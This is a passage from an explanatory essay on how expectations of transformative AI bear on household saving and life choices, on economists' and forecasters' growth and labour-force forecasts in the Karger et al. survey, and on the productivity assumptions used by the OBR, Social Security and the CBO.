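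An employee of the AI company Anthropic replied that they had dropped everything in 2021 and moved across the Pacific to join the company. Yet they thought almost nothing on Yanni's list was worth the risk of being wrong, even if only about the timing. They believed that many researchers at RAND, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, had chosen not to save for retirement during part of the Cold War. That is hearsay, but it illustrates the risk, because anyone who did so still needed the money in retirement.

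In other replies, one person planned for superintelligence as they would for a fatal car accident, by assuming it would not happen and trying to use their time well. Another had taken superintelligence by 2030 for granted since 2015, and lived on as little as possible to keep working on research ideas. The thread shows that someone can move continents because of AGI and still pay into a pension, but it can't show how common any of this is, because Yanni mostly wanted to hear from people who had changed their lives.

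There is a serious argument for running a household as if AI will not transform the world, even for someone who expects that it will. Suppose a scientist who builds systems to detect new diseases expects AI to change the world within two to five years. At work she plans for this, because AI may make dangerous pathogens easier to design and her system has to be ready first. At home she saves for retirement and brings up her children for a world much like the recent past. If AI does become extremely capable, she reasons, everyone will probably be either rich or dead, and in neither case will it matter how prudently her family managed its money. She concludes that she should prepare for a future in which AI is no more transformative than the internet, because that is where her private choices matter most.

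If she is right, transformative AI passes the first three questions and fails the fourth, because every option does equally well in the extreme futures.

The argument works for choosing between two pension funds with the same fees, since neither requires her to give up more today than the other. It works less well for deciding how much to save, because she gives up the money now but benefits from it only in some futures. The more likely the extreme futures are, the less worthwhile saving becomes, even though she can't affect those futures.

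### Three public positions on saving

IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, stopped contributing to his 401(k) about a decade ago because he believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. He puts the chance of extinction within the next ten years above 50%. The account dated from his time as an engineer at Google, and he stopped contributing after he left engineering to research AI safety full-time.

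Elon Musk gives the same advice for the opposite reason. He has suggested that AI, robots and cheap energy will make goods and services abundant and give everyone a high income, so people may not need retirement savings in 10 to 20 years and money might become irrelevant.

The columnist Allison Schrager answered Musk in a Bloomberg piece, which The Straits Times reprinted as *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*. She writes that AI may resemble railways and electricity, which transformed life while American growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Markets would then rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI disappoints instead, share prices could fall and stay down for years, and people would obviously need savings.

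Her reply to Musk depends on the future in which AI is unlike anything before it. If AI cures cancer, she argues, people will live longer, have more years of retirement to pay for, and still want human company and care. Carers' wages would probably rise, because AI could not do their work. This is a good objection to the idea that everything will become cheap at once, but it does not address Musk's claim that everyone will also have a high income, which would cover the carers' wages.

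Schrager agrees that there would be no need to save only in the case of extinction. She considers it far less likely than the other cases and says it should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy. Whether she is right about the last point depends on how much a given probability of extinction should reduce saving, which a small model can roughly estimate.

### How much a doubt should reduce saving

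Imagine a person whose life has two periods. She earns an income in the first and has nothing but her savings to live on in the second. She values spending on a logarithmic scale, which means that each doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction, and she gives satisfaction in the second period a weight of 0.9. Let *q* be the probability that her savings will matter. They fail to matter if she is dead, or so rich that they make no difference. She chooses the share *s* of her income to save that maximises

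log(1 − *s*) + 0.9 × *q* × log(*s*)

Any return on savings adds a constant to this expression and leaves her choice unchanged. She should save until the last pound costs her as much satisfaction now as it can be expected to bring later, which happens when 1/(1 − *s*) = 0.9*q*/*s*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = 0.9*q* / (1 + 0.9*q*)

If her savings are sure to matter, she saves 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of her income. If there is a 30% chance that they won't matter, *q* is 0.7 and she saves 0.63/1.63, or 39%. The last column of the table shows how much she loses by ignoring AI and saving 47% anyway, measured as the cut in income that would leave her equally badly off.

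| Chance that savings will not matter | Best share to save | Cost of saving 47% regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | none |
| 30% | 39% | 1.5% of income |
| 50% | 31% | 5.4% of income |
| 80% | 15% | 21% of income |

A 30% chance that AI will make savings irrelevant therefore cuts saving by less than a fifth. Cutting it in proportion, from 47% to 33%, would go too far, because each pound saved becomes more valuable as the total shrinks. Someone who overlooks that 30% chance loses only about as much as she would from a 1.5% pay cut. In this model, the scientist's habit of ignoring AI in household planning is a small mistake, though it would cause a large loss if the chance were 80%.

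The saving rates are unrealistically high because the saver has no state pension. Ipsos found that 61% of adults were relying or planned to rely on Social Security, so suppose she will receive a pension worth 40% of her present income, and that her savings earn no return. Her best saving rate becomes

*s* = (0.9*q* − 0.4) / (1 + 0.9*q*)

This is 26% if her savings are certain to matter and 14% if there is a 30% chance that they will not. It reaches zero once that chance is about 56%, because her pension is then enough for the futures in which she still needs money.

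So Soares's decision can be reasonable given what he believes. At a probability of extinction somewhat above 50%, this saver would be close to stopping too. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, has put the risk at 10 to 20% over a few decades, according to IBTimes UK, and admits that this is a gut feeling. With his figures and no pension, the saver would lower her saving rate from 47% to between 42% and 45%. Schrager's advice therefore holds for anyone who shares Hinton's estimate. She and Soares disagree mainly about how likely the catastrophe is.

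### When wages stop and capital still pays

All of this assumes that the extreme futures make savings irrelevant. But AI could also do most work more cheaply than people can, so that wages disappear while the owners of shares, land and machines still receive an income. Savings would then matter more to a household than anything else. Schrager leaves this possibility out of her scenarios, although it would support her conclusion.

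In a modified version of the example, the saver expects to earn half her present income in the second period, as the 37-year-old with the pension form might if she worked for part of it. In an ordinary future, she lives on those wages plus her savings. There is also a 30% chance of transformative AI, whose effect varies from case to case.

| What AI does, with a probability of 30% | Best share to save |
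|---|---|
| No AI (for comparison) | 21% |
| Makes savings irrelevant | 8% |
| Ends wages, while savings still pay | 35% |
| Either of these, with 15% for each | 26% |

The same 30% chance cuts her saving by more than half in one case and raises it by two thirds in another. Most surprisingly, when the two effects are equally likely (last row), she saves more than she would without AI. This is because if AI makes her savings irrelevant, she has only gone without some spending, but if her wages stop and she has saved nothing, she has nothing to live on.

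That result depends on the state giving her nothing. If a universal income fully replaced her lost wages, and her savings earned no more than before, she would go back to saving 21%. So her best plan depends partly on politics, and she can learn little about that from a forecast of AI's abilities.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, works out this idea for a whole economy. In his model, transformative AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year and takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the income from it now goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that control is proportional to

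(*k* / *K*)^*λ*

where *k* is the household's capital when transformative AI arrives, *K* is the average, and *λ* measures how much wealth counts. If *λ* is 0, everybody gets an equal share. If *λ* is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

When *λ* is 1, households initially save around 80% of economic output. When it is 0, they draw down capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. Both results use the same forecasts of when AI will arrive, so a survey of people's AI timelines would not be enough to determine whether they should save more or less.

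Much of the extra saving in the model achieves nothing, because all households start with the same wealth and all save more to get ahead of the others, so none gains a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. A single real household is in a different position because most of its neighbours are not competing in this way.

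He calls the saving rates "admittedly extreme" and expects obstacles such as limits on borrowing to make real responses milder. The model also leaves out the risk of human extinction, which would lower saving. He says that average households probably don't share the forecasts he used, and that many may not be paying attention to AI at all. That fits Ipsos's finding that 64% of non-retired people were more focused on their current finances than on planning for retirement. Interest rates, however, are a more sensitive indicator of what savers expect.

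The same disagreement appears in advice for people who expect AGI. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends taking the family trip to Italy now, because the money would add little to a much richer life in 2040 if AGI goes well, and everyone may be dead by then if it goes badly. A reader commented that people should build up capital before the value of labour approaches zero. The author answered that most readers would not have time to save enough to live on for good, but endorsed an emergency fund. The reader replied that some capital would still be better than none, especially outside the United States, in countries with no big AI companies to tax. In Maresca's terms, the author assumes a low *λ* and the reader a high one.

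### Which choices could come out differently

Career choice is the clearest case where thinking about AI could change a household's decision. Long training takes years and money, the returns come over decades, and careers differ in how exposed they are to AI. The pension saver's even odds of AGI within 15 years amount to roughly a 5% chance each year. At that rate, there is a 19% chance that AGI arrives during a four-year degree and a 40% chance that it arrives during ten years of medical training.

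Medicine may still be a good choice. A doctor might be better protected from automation than a programmer if patients want a human or the law requires one. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* predicts that the jobs that resist automation longest will revolve around human relationships, and Schrager expects carers' wages to rise. Both predictions are guesses, but they are relevant to choosing a degree in a way that they aren't to choosing a pension fund. An 18-year-old who never thinks about AI may miss something important when choosing a degree, even if thinking about it wouldn't have changed her choice.

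Spending that is hard to recover is another case. Suppose solar panels cost $15,000 and save a family $1,000 a year for 25 years, or $25,000 ignoring interest. If each year brings a 5% chance that AI makes electricity cheap or irrelevant, and so makes the remaining savings worthless, the expected return falls to about $13,700 and the family should keep its money. But if data centres push up the price of power instead, the panels become a better purchase. A family that is unsure which will happen has some reason to prefer investments it can sell, and perhaps to rent rather than buy.

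AI affects when to have children more than whether to have them. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* tells readers not to rush, predicting that in the 2030s having a baby will be about as routine for women in their 40s as it is for women in their 30s now. If the medical advances this requires come late, a woman who waited for them may lose the chance to have a child, whereas a couple who didn't wait lose much less if the advances come early. The Anthropic employee's warning about getting the timing wrong therefore applies more to having children than to pensions. Other people might have children sooner, to have more ordinary years with them before transformative AI arrives. A couple who mainly want to raise a child have less reason to reconsider having one than a couple who mainly look forward to grandchildren.

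Some medical decisions also depend on timing. An operation that brings months of discomfort for a benefit spread over 30 years is less attractive if a better treatment may arrive in ten, and a patient whose condition is stable can often wait. Expecting AGI is a much weaker reason to take up smoking, because smoking also does harm within a few years, and a smoker who turns out to be wrong about AGI cannot undo that harm.

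Ordinary retirement saving is near the other end of the scale. For someone who saves a modest part of her pay, a moderate probability of AGI gives reasons both to save less and to save more, and getting the balance slightly wrong does little harm. An employer's matching contribution can easily outweigh the difference. How much investment risk to take probably deserves more thought than how much to contribute each month, because shares would give her a claim on AI's profits that bonds and cash would not. Schrager describes her own index fund as a bet on AI's success. But in her disappointing scenario, share prices fall and do not recover for years, which would hurt a saver who had moved everything into AI companies.

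The woman with the pension form can also change her contribution next year, but a degree, a house or a decision about children commits her for much longer, so if she has time to think about AI for only one decision this year, the contribution is a poor choice.

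## Economists and forecasters: growth with and without an AI scenario

The wage growth assumed in the 37-year-old's pension form is based on a forecast of economic growth. Economists who make such forecasts have far more time to consider AI than she does, and Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) paid a group of them to do so for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

A survey conducted from October 2025 to February 2026 covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Each respondent forecast the American economy around 2030 and 2050, both taking everything into account and assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI. Comparing the answers shows how much weight respondents give AI in a growth forecast once someone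 has raised it.

The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts who received an invitation finished it. Two of the 69 economists came from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for having too many Europeans and early-career economists. They couldn't correct for interest in AI, which probably made some economists more likely to take part.

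### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, regardless of how many people use it. A capability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable.

With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews at the level of a good PhD student and handles about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. With moderate progress, AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and draft a novel that a publisher would accept with normal editing, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. With rapid progress, AI programs at least as well as any freelancer, and research that used to take years takes days, weeks or months. AI agents can also run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can fix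 the plumbing in any home in the world.

The rapid scenario describes AI that resembles AGI. It contains nothing about the size of the economy, so respondents had to judge for themselves whether such AI would also be transformative.

For each scenario, respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would pick it most often as the best match. The table shows the average probabilities.

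| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The average economist therefore gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance. The question included an earlier panel's answers (29.8% slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid), so these figures are not entirely independent judgments. The economists' average for moderate progress is within a percentage point of the panel's, but they considered rapid progress less likely than the panel did.

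### The growth forecasts

Taking everything into account, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49. It had grown by 2.4% a year over the previous five years. Under slow AI progress, the median forecast fell to 2.0% for both periods. Under moderate progress it was 2.6% for the first period and 2.8% for the second, and under rapid progress it was 3.3% and 3.5%.

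Published growth figures for the survey's rapid scenario differ because they cover different groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title as the paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives 3.5%, the economists' median for 2045–49. The paper's abstract gives "around 4%", the median for economists and AI experts combined in the same years. The AI experts' own median was 5.3%. Without weighting, the economists' median would have been 4.0%.

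An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one that grows by 2.5% takes 28. Karger and colleagues filled in the years between the two periods with a straight line and found that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. That would be a large gain, but they note that no group forecast growth close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

### Do the forecasts add up?

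Because an unconditional forecast should already allow for every scenario, it should equal the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If *p* is a scenario's probability and *g* is growth in that scenario,

unconditional growth = *p*(slow) × *g*(slow) + *p*(moderate) × *g*(moderate) + *p*(rapid) × *g*(rapid)

For the economists in 2025–29, the right-hand side is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or 2.5%, which matches their unconditional forecast. If an economist agreed that AI might advance quickly but left that possibility out of her main forecast, she would fail this test, because her unconditional forecast would be too close to her slow-progress forecast. The table applies the same sum to each group's published figures.

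| Group | Years | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists | 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2025–29 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2045–49 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2025–29 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
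| Superforecasters | 2045–49 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| General public | 2045–49 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

Most of the pairs are within 0.2 points of each other. The largest gap is among the AI experts, whose unconditional forecast for 2045–49 is 0.7 points lower than their scenarios imply. This gap doesn't show that they forgot to include AI, because the formula holds exactly only for averages, and these are medians. A quarter of the AI experts put unconditional growth in 2045–49 at 5.5% or more, which would raise an average considerably but not a median. The median is also uncertain, with only 47 people in the group. Karger and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 4.5%, which includes the 3.7% implied by the scenarios.

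The good match elsewhere is partly due to the researchers, who checked each person's answers for contradictions and invited those with inconsistent forecasts to revise them. They report that the revisions made little difference to the group figures, but the published forecasts still come from people who had help making their answers consistent.

A median growth forecast of 2.5% is compatible with a serious chance of explosive growth. If the economists had expected growth of 30% a year in the rapid scenario, their average expectation for 2025–29 would be 6.2%, but the median outcome would hardly change, because there would still be an 86% chance of fairly ordinary growth. But most of these economists did not see such a chance, and even assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave only a 10% chance that growth in 2045–49 would exceed 7%.

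### People whose range is too narrow

The survey also allows a test of each person separately, because respondents gave a range as well as a central forecast. Someone who allows for a wild scenario should be less certain about the future overall. For two scenarios, with probability *p* for the rapid one,

overall variance = *p* × variance if rapid + (1 − *p*) × variance if not + *p*(1 − *p*) × (difference between the two averages)²

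where variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Imagine a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 6% in that case, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and growth of 2% otherwise. Even if she had no doubt at all about the 2%, her overall forecast should have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If she reports an overall range with a standard deviation of 1 point, she can't have given the rapid scenario its full 20%.

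Karger and colleagues found a good number of forecasts like this, even after the revisions. For growth in 2025–29, the ranges were impossible to reconcile for 7% of the economists, 17% of the superforecasters, 22% of the AI experts and 38% of the public. For 2045–49 the shares were 16%, 9%, 13% and 41%. (The paper's text gives a somewhat higher range for economists across all questions than its table does.)

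This is the survey's strongest evidence that people accept a scenario and then leave it out of their forecasts. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers had to fit a smooth curve to three numbers from each person, and they acknowledge that a poor fit could produce the same result. Still, the test showed far more contradictions among the public than among economists or superforecasters, as one would expect if combining scenarios takes practice.

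### Fewer people in the labour force

AI makes more difference to the economists' forecasts of labour-force participation. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over, outside institutions and the armed forces, who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to be 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. With rapid AI progress, the median forecasts were 59.3% and 55.0%.

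Part of the fall to 55% is due to ageing, which would reduce participation even if AI stopped improving. The economists expected 59.2% in 2050 with slow AI progress, and Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. In a population of about 270 million, that is 11 million fewer workers, which they round to 10 million. The calculation assumes that the slow and rapid scenarios differ only in AI progress, though they could also differ in politics or immigration.

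The same economists expected unemployment in 2050 to be 5% unconditionally and 6% with rapid AI progress. The difference is small because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so a planner who watched only the unemployment rate could miss most of the change.

The forecasts match less closely in the coherence test here. Weighting the economists' scenarios by their probabilities gives a participation rate of 57.6% in 2050, 0.7 points below their unconditional forecast. The gap is again small enough that using medians could explain it. These forecasts also depend more than the others on how respondents are weighted. Without weighting respondents, the economists' figure for 2050 would be 60.0% unconditionally and 58.0% with rapid progress.

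### What the economists disagree about

Economists' growth forecasts might differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about how improved AI will affect the economy. Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the forecasts into four parts.

Their method is easiest to follow with an invented pair of forecasters from the paper's appendix. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Overall, the first expects growth of 4.4% and the second about 2.8%, mainly because of the different odds they give to rapid progress. Differences over the odds account for 11% of the total variance in this example, and differences over growth within each scenario account for 3%. (The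 rest is each person's own uncertainty.)

The real economists show the opposite pattern.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
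| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2025–29, economists' disagreement about what happens within a scenario accounts for about 50 times as much variance as their disagreement about which scenario will happen. Both are small compared with the uncertainty each economist reported.

Two features of the method exaggerate the contrast. First, the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. This can't explain much of the contrast, because the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points in 2025–29. Second, and more seriously, the "rapid" scenario covers everything from AI that barely meets its definition to AI far beyond any human. Two economists who pictured different systems would therefore seem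 to disagree about economics when they really disagreed about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations suggest that people who departed from the scenario did so in a similar way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

### Why the forecasts are modest

A growth forecast near the historical rate could come from someone who forgot about advanced AI, thinks it unlikely, or expects it but doubts that it will change growth much. The conditional forecasts help to distinguish these cases.

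Everyone in this survey had just read several pages about what AI might do by 2030, so they could not simply have forgotten about it. The low probability they gave to rapid AI progress explains only a little of the gap between the median economist and people who predict explosive growth. If she became certain of rapid progress, her growth forecast would rise from 2.5% to 3.3% for 2025–29, and to 3.5% for 2045–49. The rest of the gap comes from what she thinks very capable AI would do.

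In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity. They also mentioned ageing, lower immigration, trade wars, limited supplies of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some pointed out that if AI led many people to stop working, that would reduce output. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

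Slow adoption is a convincing reason to forecast modest growth for 2025–29, but by 2045 firms would have had 14 years to use AI that matches the best human workers and costs no more to employ. Electrification took a long time, but people had to install it and reorganise work around it, whereas AI in the rapid scenario could do much of that itself. An economist could still reply that some work will always need a person, so the slowest sectors would hold back the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), whose review Karger and colleagues cite, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. The economists in the survey were answering about an earlier date, which explains part of the difference.

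The growth periods could also miss some effects of rapid progress. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth period ends at the start of that year and the second starts in 2045. A boom that began and ended between them would appear in neither. Ten years of 10% growth would make the economy 2.6 times as large, compared with 1.4 times at 3.4%, but someone who expected such a boom could still forecast 3.5% growth for 2045–49.

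Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past because the survey page displayed a graph of historical growth beside each question. In the model of Bordalo and co-authors, people imagine new events by recalling similar ones, so respondents would do this even without a graph. Economists who think of electricity and personal computers when they imagine advanced AI will arrive at growth rates like those of the 20th century. They may still be right, since nobody has an example of AGI to study and the record of earlier technologies is the only evidence of how economies absorb new ones.

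By contrast, the institute found that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 emphasised scientific breakthroughs. Some of them were unsure whether American GDP would include an economy in outer space, or whether the United States would still exist.

### From forecast to policy

An AI scenario that barely changes the expected growth rate may still matter to a decision. Assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that labour force participation in 2050 would be 45.5% or lower, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the labour force. Pension systems and income taxes that worked at 58% could fail at 45%. Karger and colleagues conclude that policymakers can't plan only for the median outcome if progress is rapid.

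The survey included six policies, and 71.8% of economists supported the one to retrain workers displaced by automation. They expected it to raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by a full point with rapid progress. Only 13.7% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public.

The forecasts explain little of that difference, because the two groups expected almost the same growth and the public was slightly more hopeful about participation. Attitudes to government probably matter more. The researchers asked about support without specifying a scenario, so the answers can't show whether an economist who became convinced of rapid progress would change her mind about the job guarantee. Asking about support under a rapid-progress scenario would have tested directly whether AI changes the decision.

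### Eight hours of reminders

The survey measures how far economists accept the prospect of advanced AI when asked about it, and how well they carry that view into a growth forecast, but not whether AI comes to mind when they make an ordinary forecast. The questionnaire opened by asking about AI's effect on society by 2050, and one possible answer was a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution. Respondents then read the scenarios and took a short quiz on current AI, so they were already thinking about AI when they reached the questions about growth. Describing advanced AI in such detail may also have raised the probabilities that respondents gave it, as unpacking does in other settings.

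Karger and colleagues put the typical government or commercial forecast for medium-term growth at 2.0% a year, half a point below the unconditional forecast from the economists in their study and the same as those economists' forecast for slow AI progress. Forecasters may leave out faster AI progress when nobody raises it. But the government and commercial forecasts came from different people using different methods, and some may have already included a boost from AI.

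Asking a random half of the economists the growth question before any mention of AI would remove those differences. Karger and colleagues would only need to reorder their existing questions.

### Whether answers agree from one question to the next

A person's economic forecast should also be consistent with when she expects AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and people who work at AI companies or in AI policy. In February 2026, the institute gave 231 of these experts a shorter version of the survey.

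The economists on the panel gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, twice that of the economists in the main survey. Their unconditional growth forecast for 2025–29 was still 2.5%, the same as in the main survey, and their forecast for 2045–49 was 3.0%. The higher probability should have little effect on the forecast, because moving ten points of probability to a scenario that adds about one point of growth should raise it by only 0.1 points.

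*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when the institute's panel expected AGI, based on a survey in April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

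Experts on the same panel had forecast growth of 3.0% in 2045–49 unconditionally, 2.5% with slow progress and 5.0% with rapid progress. If growth is 2.5% without AGI and there is a 40% chance of AGI, growth with AGI must be about 3.75% to produce the overall figure of 3.0%. That is well below the panel's 5.0% for rapid progress. The experts may not have fully factored the AGI date into their growth forecast. The gap could also arise because AGI that arrived in 2049 would have no time to affect growth in the 2040s, and because the calculation again treats medians as averages.

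In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the institute found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the panel's date for AGI is probably too late. An earlier date would change the growth forecasts less than one might expect, because economists disagree mostly about how capable AI would affect an economy, which benchmarks don't measure.

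Even forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how the question is worded. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Its forecasts are now of historical interest, but the survey included a useful experiment. Some researchers gave the probability that human-level AI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both versions describe the same probability curve, so they should produce the same date, but the second produced timelines 57% shorter. A 2016 survey had found a difference in the same direction.

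The researchers' forecasts for particular tasks also changed separately from their forecast for human-level AI. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast date for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level AI moved from 2058 to 2060. It is odd that the first date changed so much when the second barely changed, though the forecasts don't contradict each other, because writing a bestseller is only one of the things human-level AI would have to do. The samples were different, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the date for human-level AI among the 49 people who answered in both years.

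The pension saver's estimate of a 50% chance of AGI within 15 years may depend just as much on how the question was worded. If she responds to wording as those researchers did, she would have said about 35 years had the pollster asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%. That would move AGI's arrival from when she is 52, midway through the period when she is paying into her pension, to when she is 72 and probably living on it.

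## Official projections: budgets, pensions, population and climate

When the office worker with the pension form is 72, part of her income will probably come from the state. Governments employ forecasters to work out whether they can afford these payments. The forecasters have to publish a figure for economic growth in the 2050s and explain how they chose it, so we can check whether their assumptions account for AI.

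The most important of these assumptions is productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per hour worked. Over several decades it largely determines how much income a government can tax.

### Three agencies and what they assume

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) examines the British government's finances independently of ministers. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects taxes, spending and debt over 50 years and assumes that productivity will grow by an average of 1.4% a year. Growth has averaged only about 0.5% since the 2008 financial crisis, and the OBR expects it to improve partly because of AI. It projects that growth in total factor productivity, the efficiency with which the economy uses its workers and equipment, will rise from 0.8% to 1.0% a year over a decade as the damage from Brexit fades and AI's contribution grows. AI therefore accounts for only part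 of a small increase of 0.2 percentage points, although the initial 0.8% may already include some contribution from AI.

Social Security's trustees make projections 75 years ahead, assuming that productivity grows by 1.63% a year, or by 1.93% in a more favourable alternative and 1.33% in a less favourable one. *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) gives the reasoning. The agency's actuaries contrast the views of the economist Robert Gordon, who doubts that anything as powerful as electricity is on the way, with those of Erik Brynjolfsson, who thinks AI is that powerful and that its benefits are slow to appear because firms must first reorganise. The actuaries accept that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions, but they find no consensus on how much it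 will raise productivity growth, or for how long.

The actuaries then use AI to defend their existing assumption that American productivity will grow by 1.63% a year. The trustees had also assumed 1.63% in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Productivity grew by only 1.20% a year from 2007 to 2019, so growth would have to speed up to reach 1.63%, and the actuaries reason that a temporary boost from AI would help. Growth averaged 1.90% from 2019 to 2024, but the pandemic makes those years hard to interpret.

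The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes ten-year projections for the US Congress and extends them to 30 years. In its latest baseline, CBO (2026) includes faster productivity growth as more firms adopt generative AI. The boost is 0.1 percentage points from 2026 to 2036, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, by the think tank AEI. If that applies every year, AI would make the economy about 1% larger after a decade. CBO expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year, well below the 2.5% that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected for the late 2020s.

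| Projection | Years ahead | Productivity growth a year | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public finances | 50 | 1.4% | In the baseline, a range of outside estimates and a text box on tax |
| US Social Security | 75 | 1.63% | In the argument for the assumption, but not as a change to it |
| US federal budget | 10, extended to 30 | 1.32% (for 2035–55, from the 2025 edition) | In the ten-year baseline |

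### Tenths of a point

All three agencies consider AI, but as something that adds tenths of a percentage point to growth. David Miles, a member of the committee that leads the OBR, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee in July that the impact of AI in the central scenario was "meaningful but definitely not transformational", and "ludicrously pessimistic" compared with what optimists expect (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He noted that two recent Nobel laureates who have studied AI and growth disagree, with Daron Acemoglu expecting a negligible effect on productivity and Philippe Aghion expecting a transformation.

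The OBR cites estimates that AI could add anything from under 0.2 to 0.8 points a year to productivity growth. Its most favourable growth scenario adds only 0.4 points, because the OBR based it on the growth rate in the decades before the financial crisis. No scenario covers the upper end of the estimates, and even that is far from transformative. An extra 0.8 points a year would make the economy about 50% larger after 50 years than it would otherwise be. At the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI discuss, the economy would grow that much in about 18 months.

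It is reasonable to base projections on history, but the result depends on the period chosen. SSA goes back no further than 65 years because older American statistics are less reliable, and all of those years came long after industrialisation. The OBR's estimates for 18th-century Britain show output per hour falling by almost 0.25% a year between 1761 and 1800, when the industrial revolution was already under way. A forecaster in 1800 who extrapolated from those 40 years would have predicted that productivity would keep falling, but it grew over the next two centuries.

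SSA's actuaries do adjust past trends for changes they can foresee. Productivity used to grow partly because people left farming for better-paid work, but farming now takes up only 1.4% of working hours, so that shift can't happen again on the same scale. The actuaries also account for education levels rising more slowly than before. Both adjustments reduce expected growth. They are easier to justify than an adjustment for AI because the move out of farming has already happened and can be measured. But actuaries who adjust only for well-documented changes will tend to account for old sources of growth running out before they account for new ones.

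### One percentage point for 30 years

Small differences in growth add up. In the OBR's baseline, output per person grows by 1.4% a year. Over 30 years that multiplies it by

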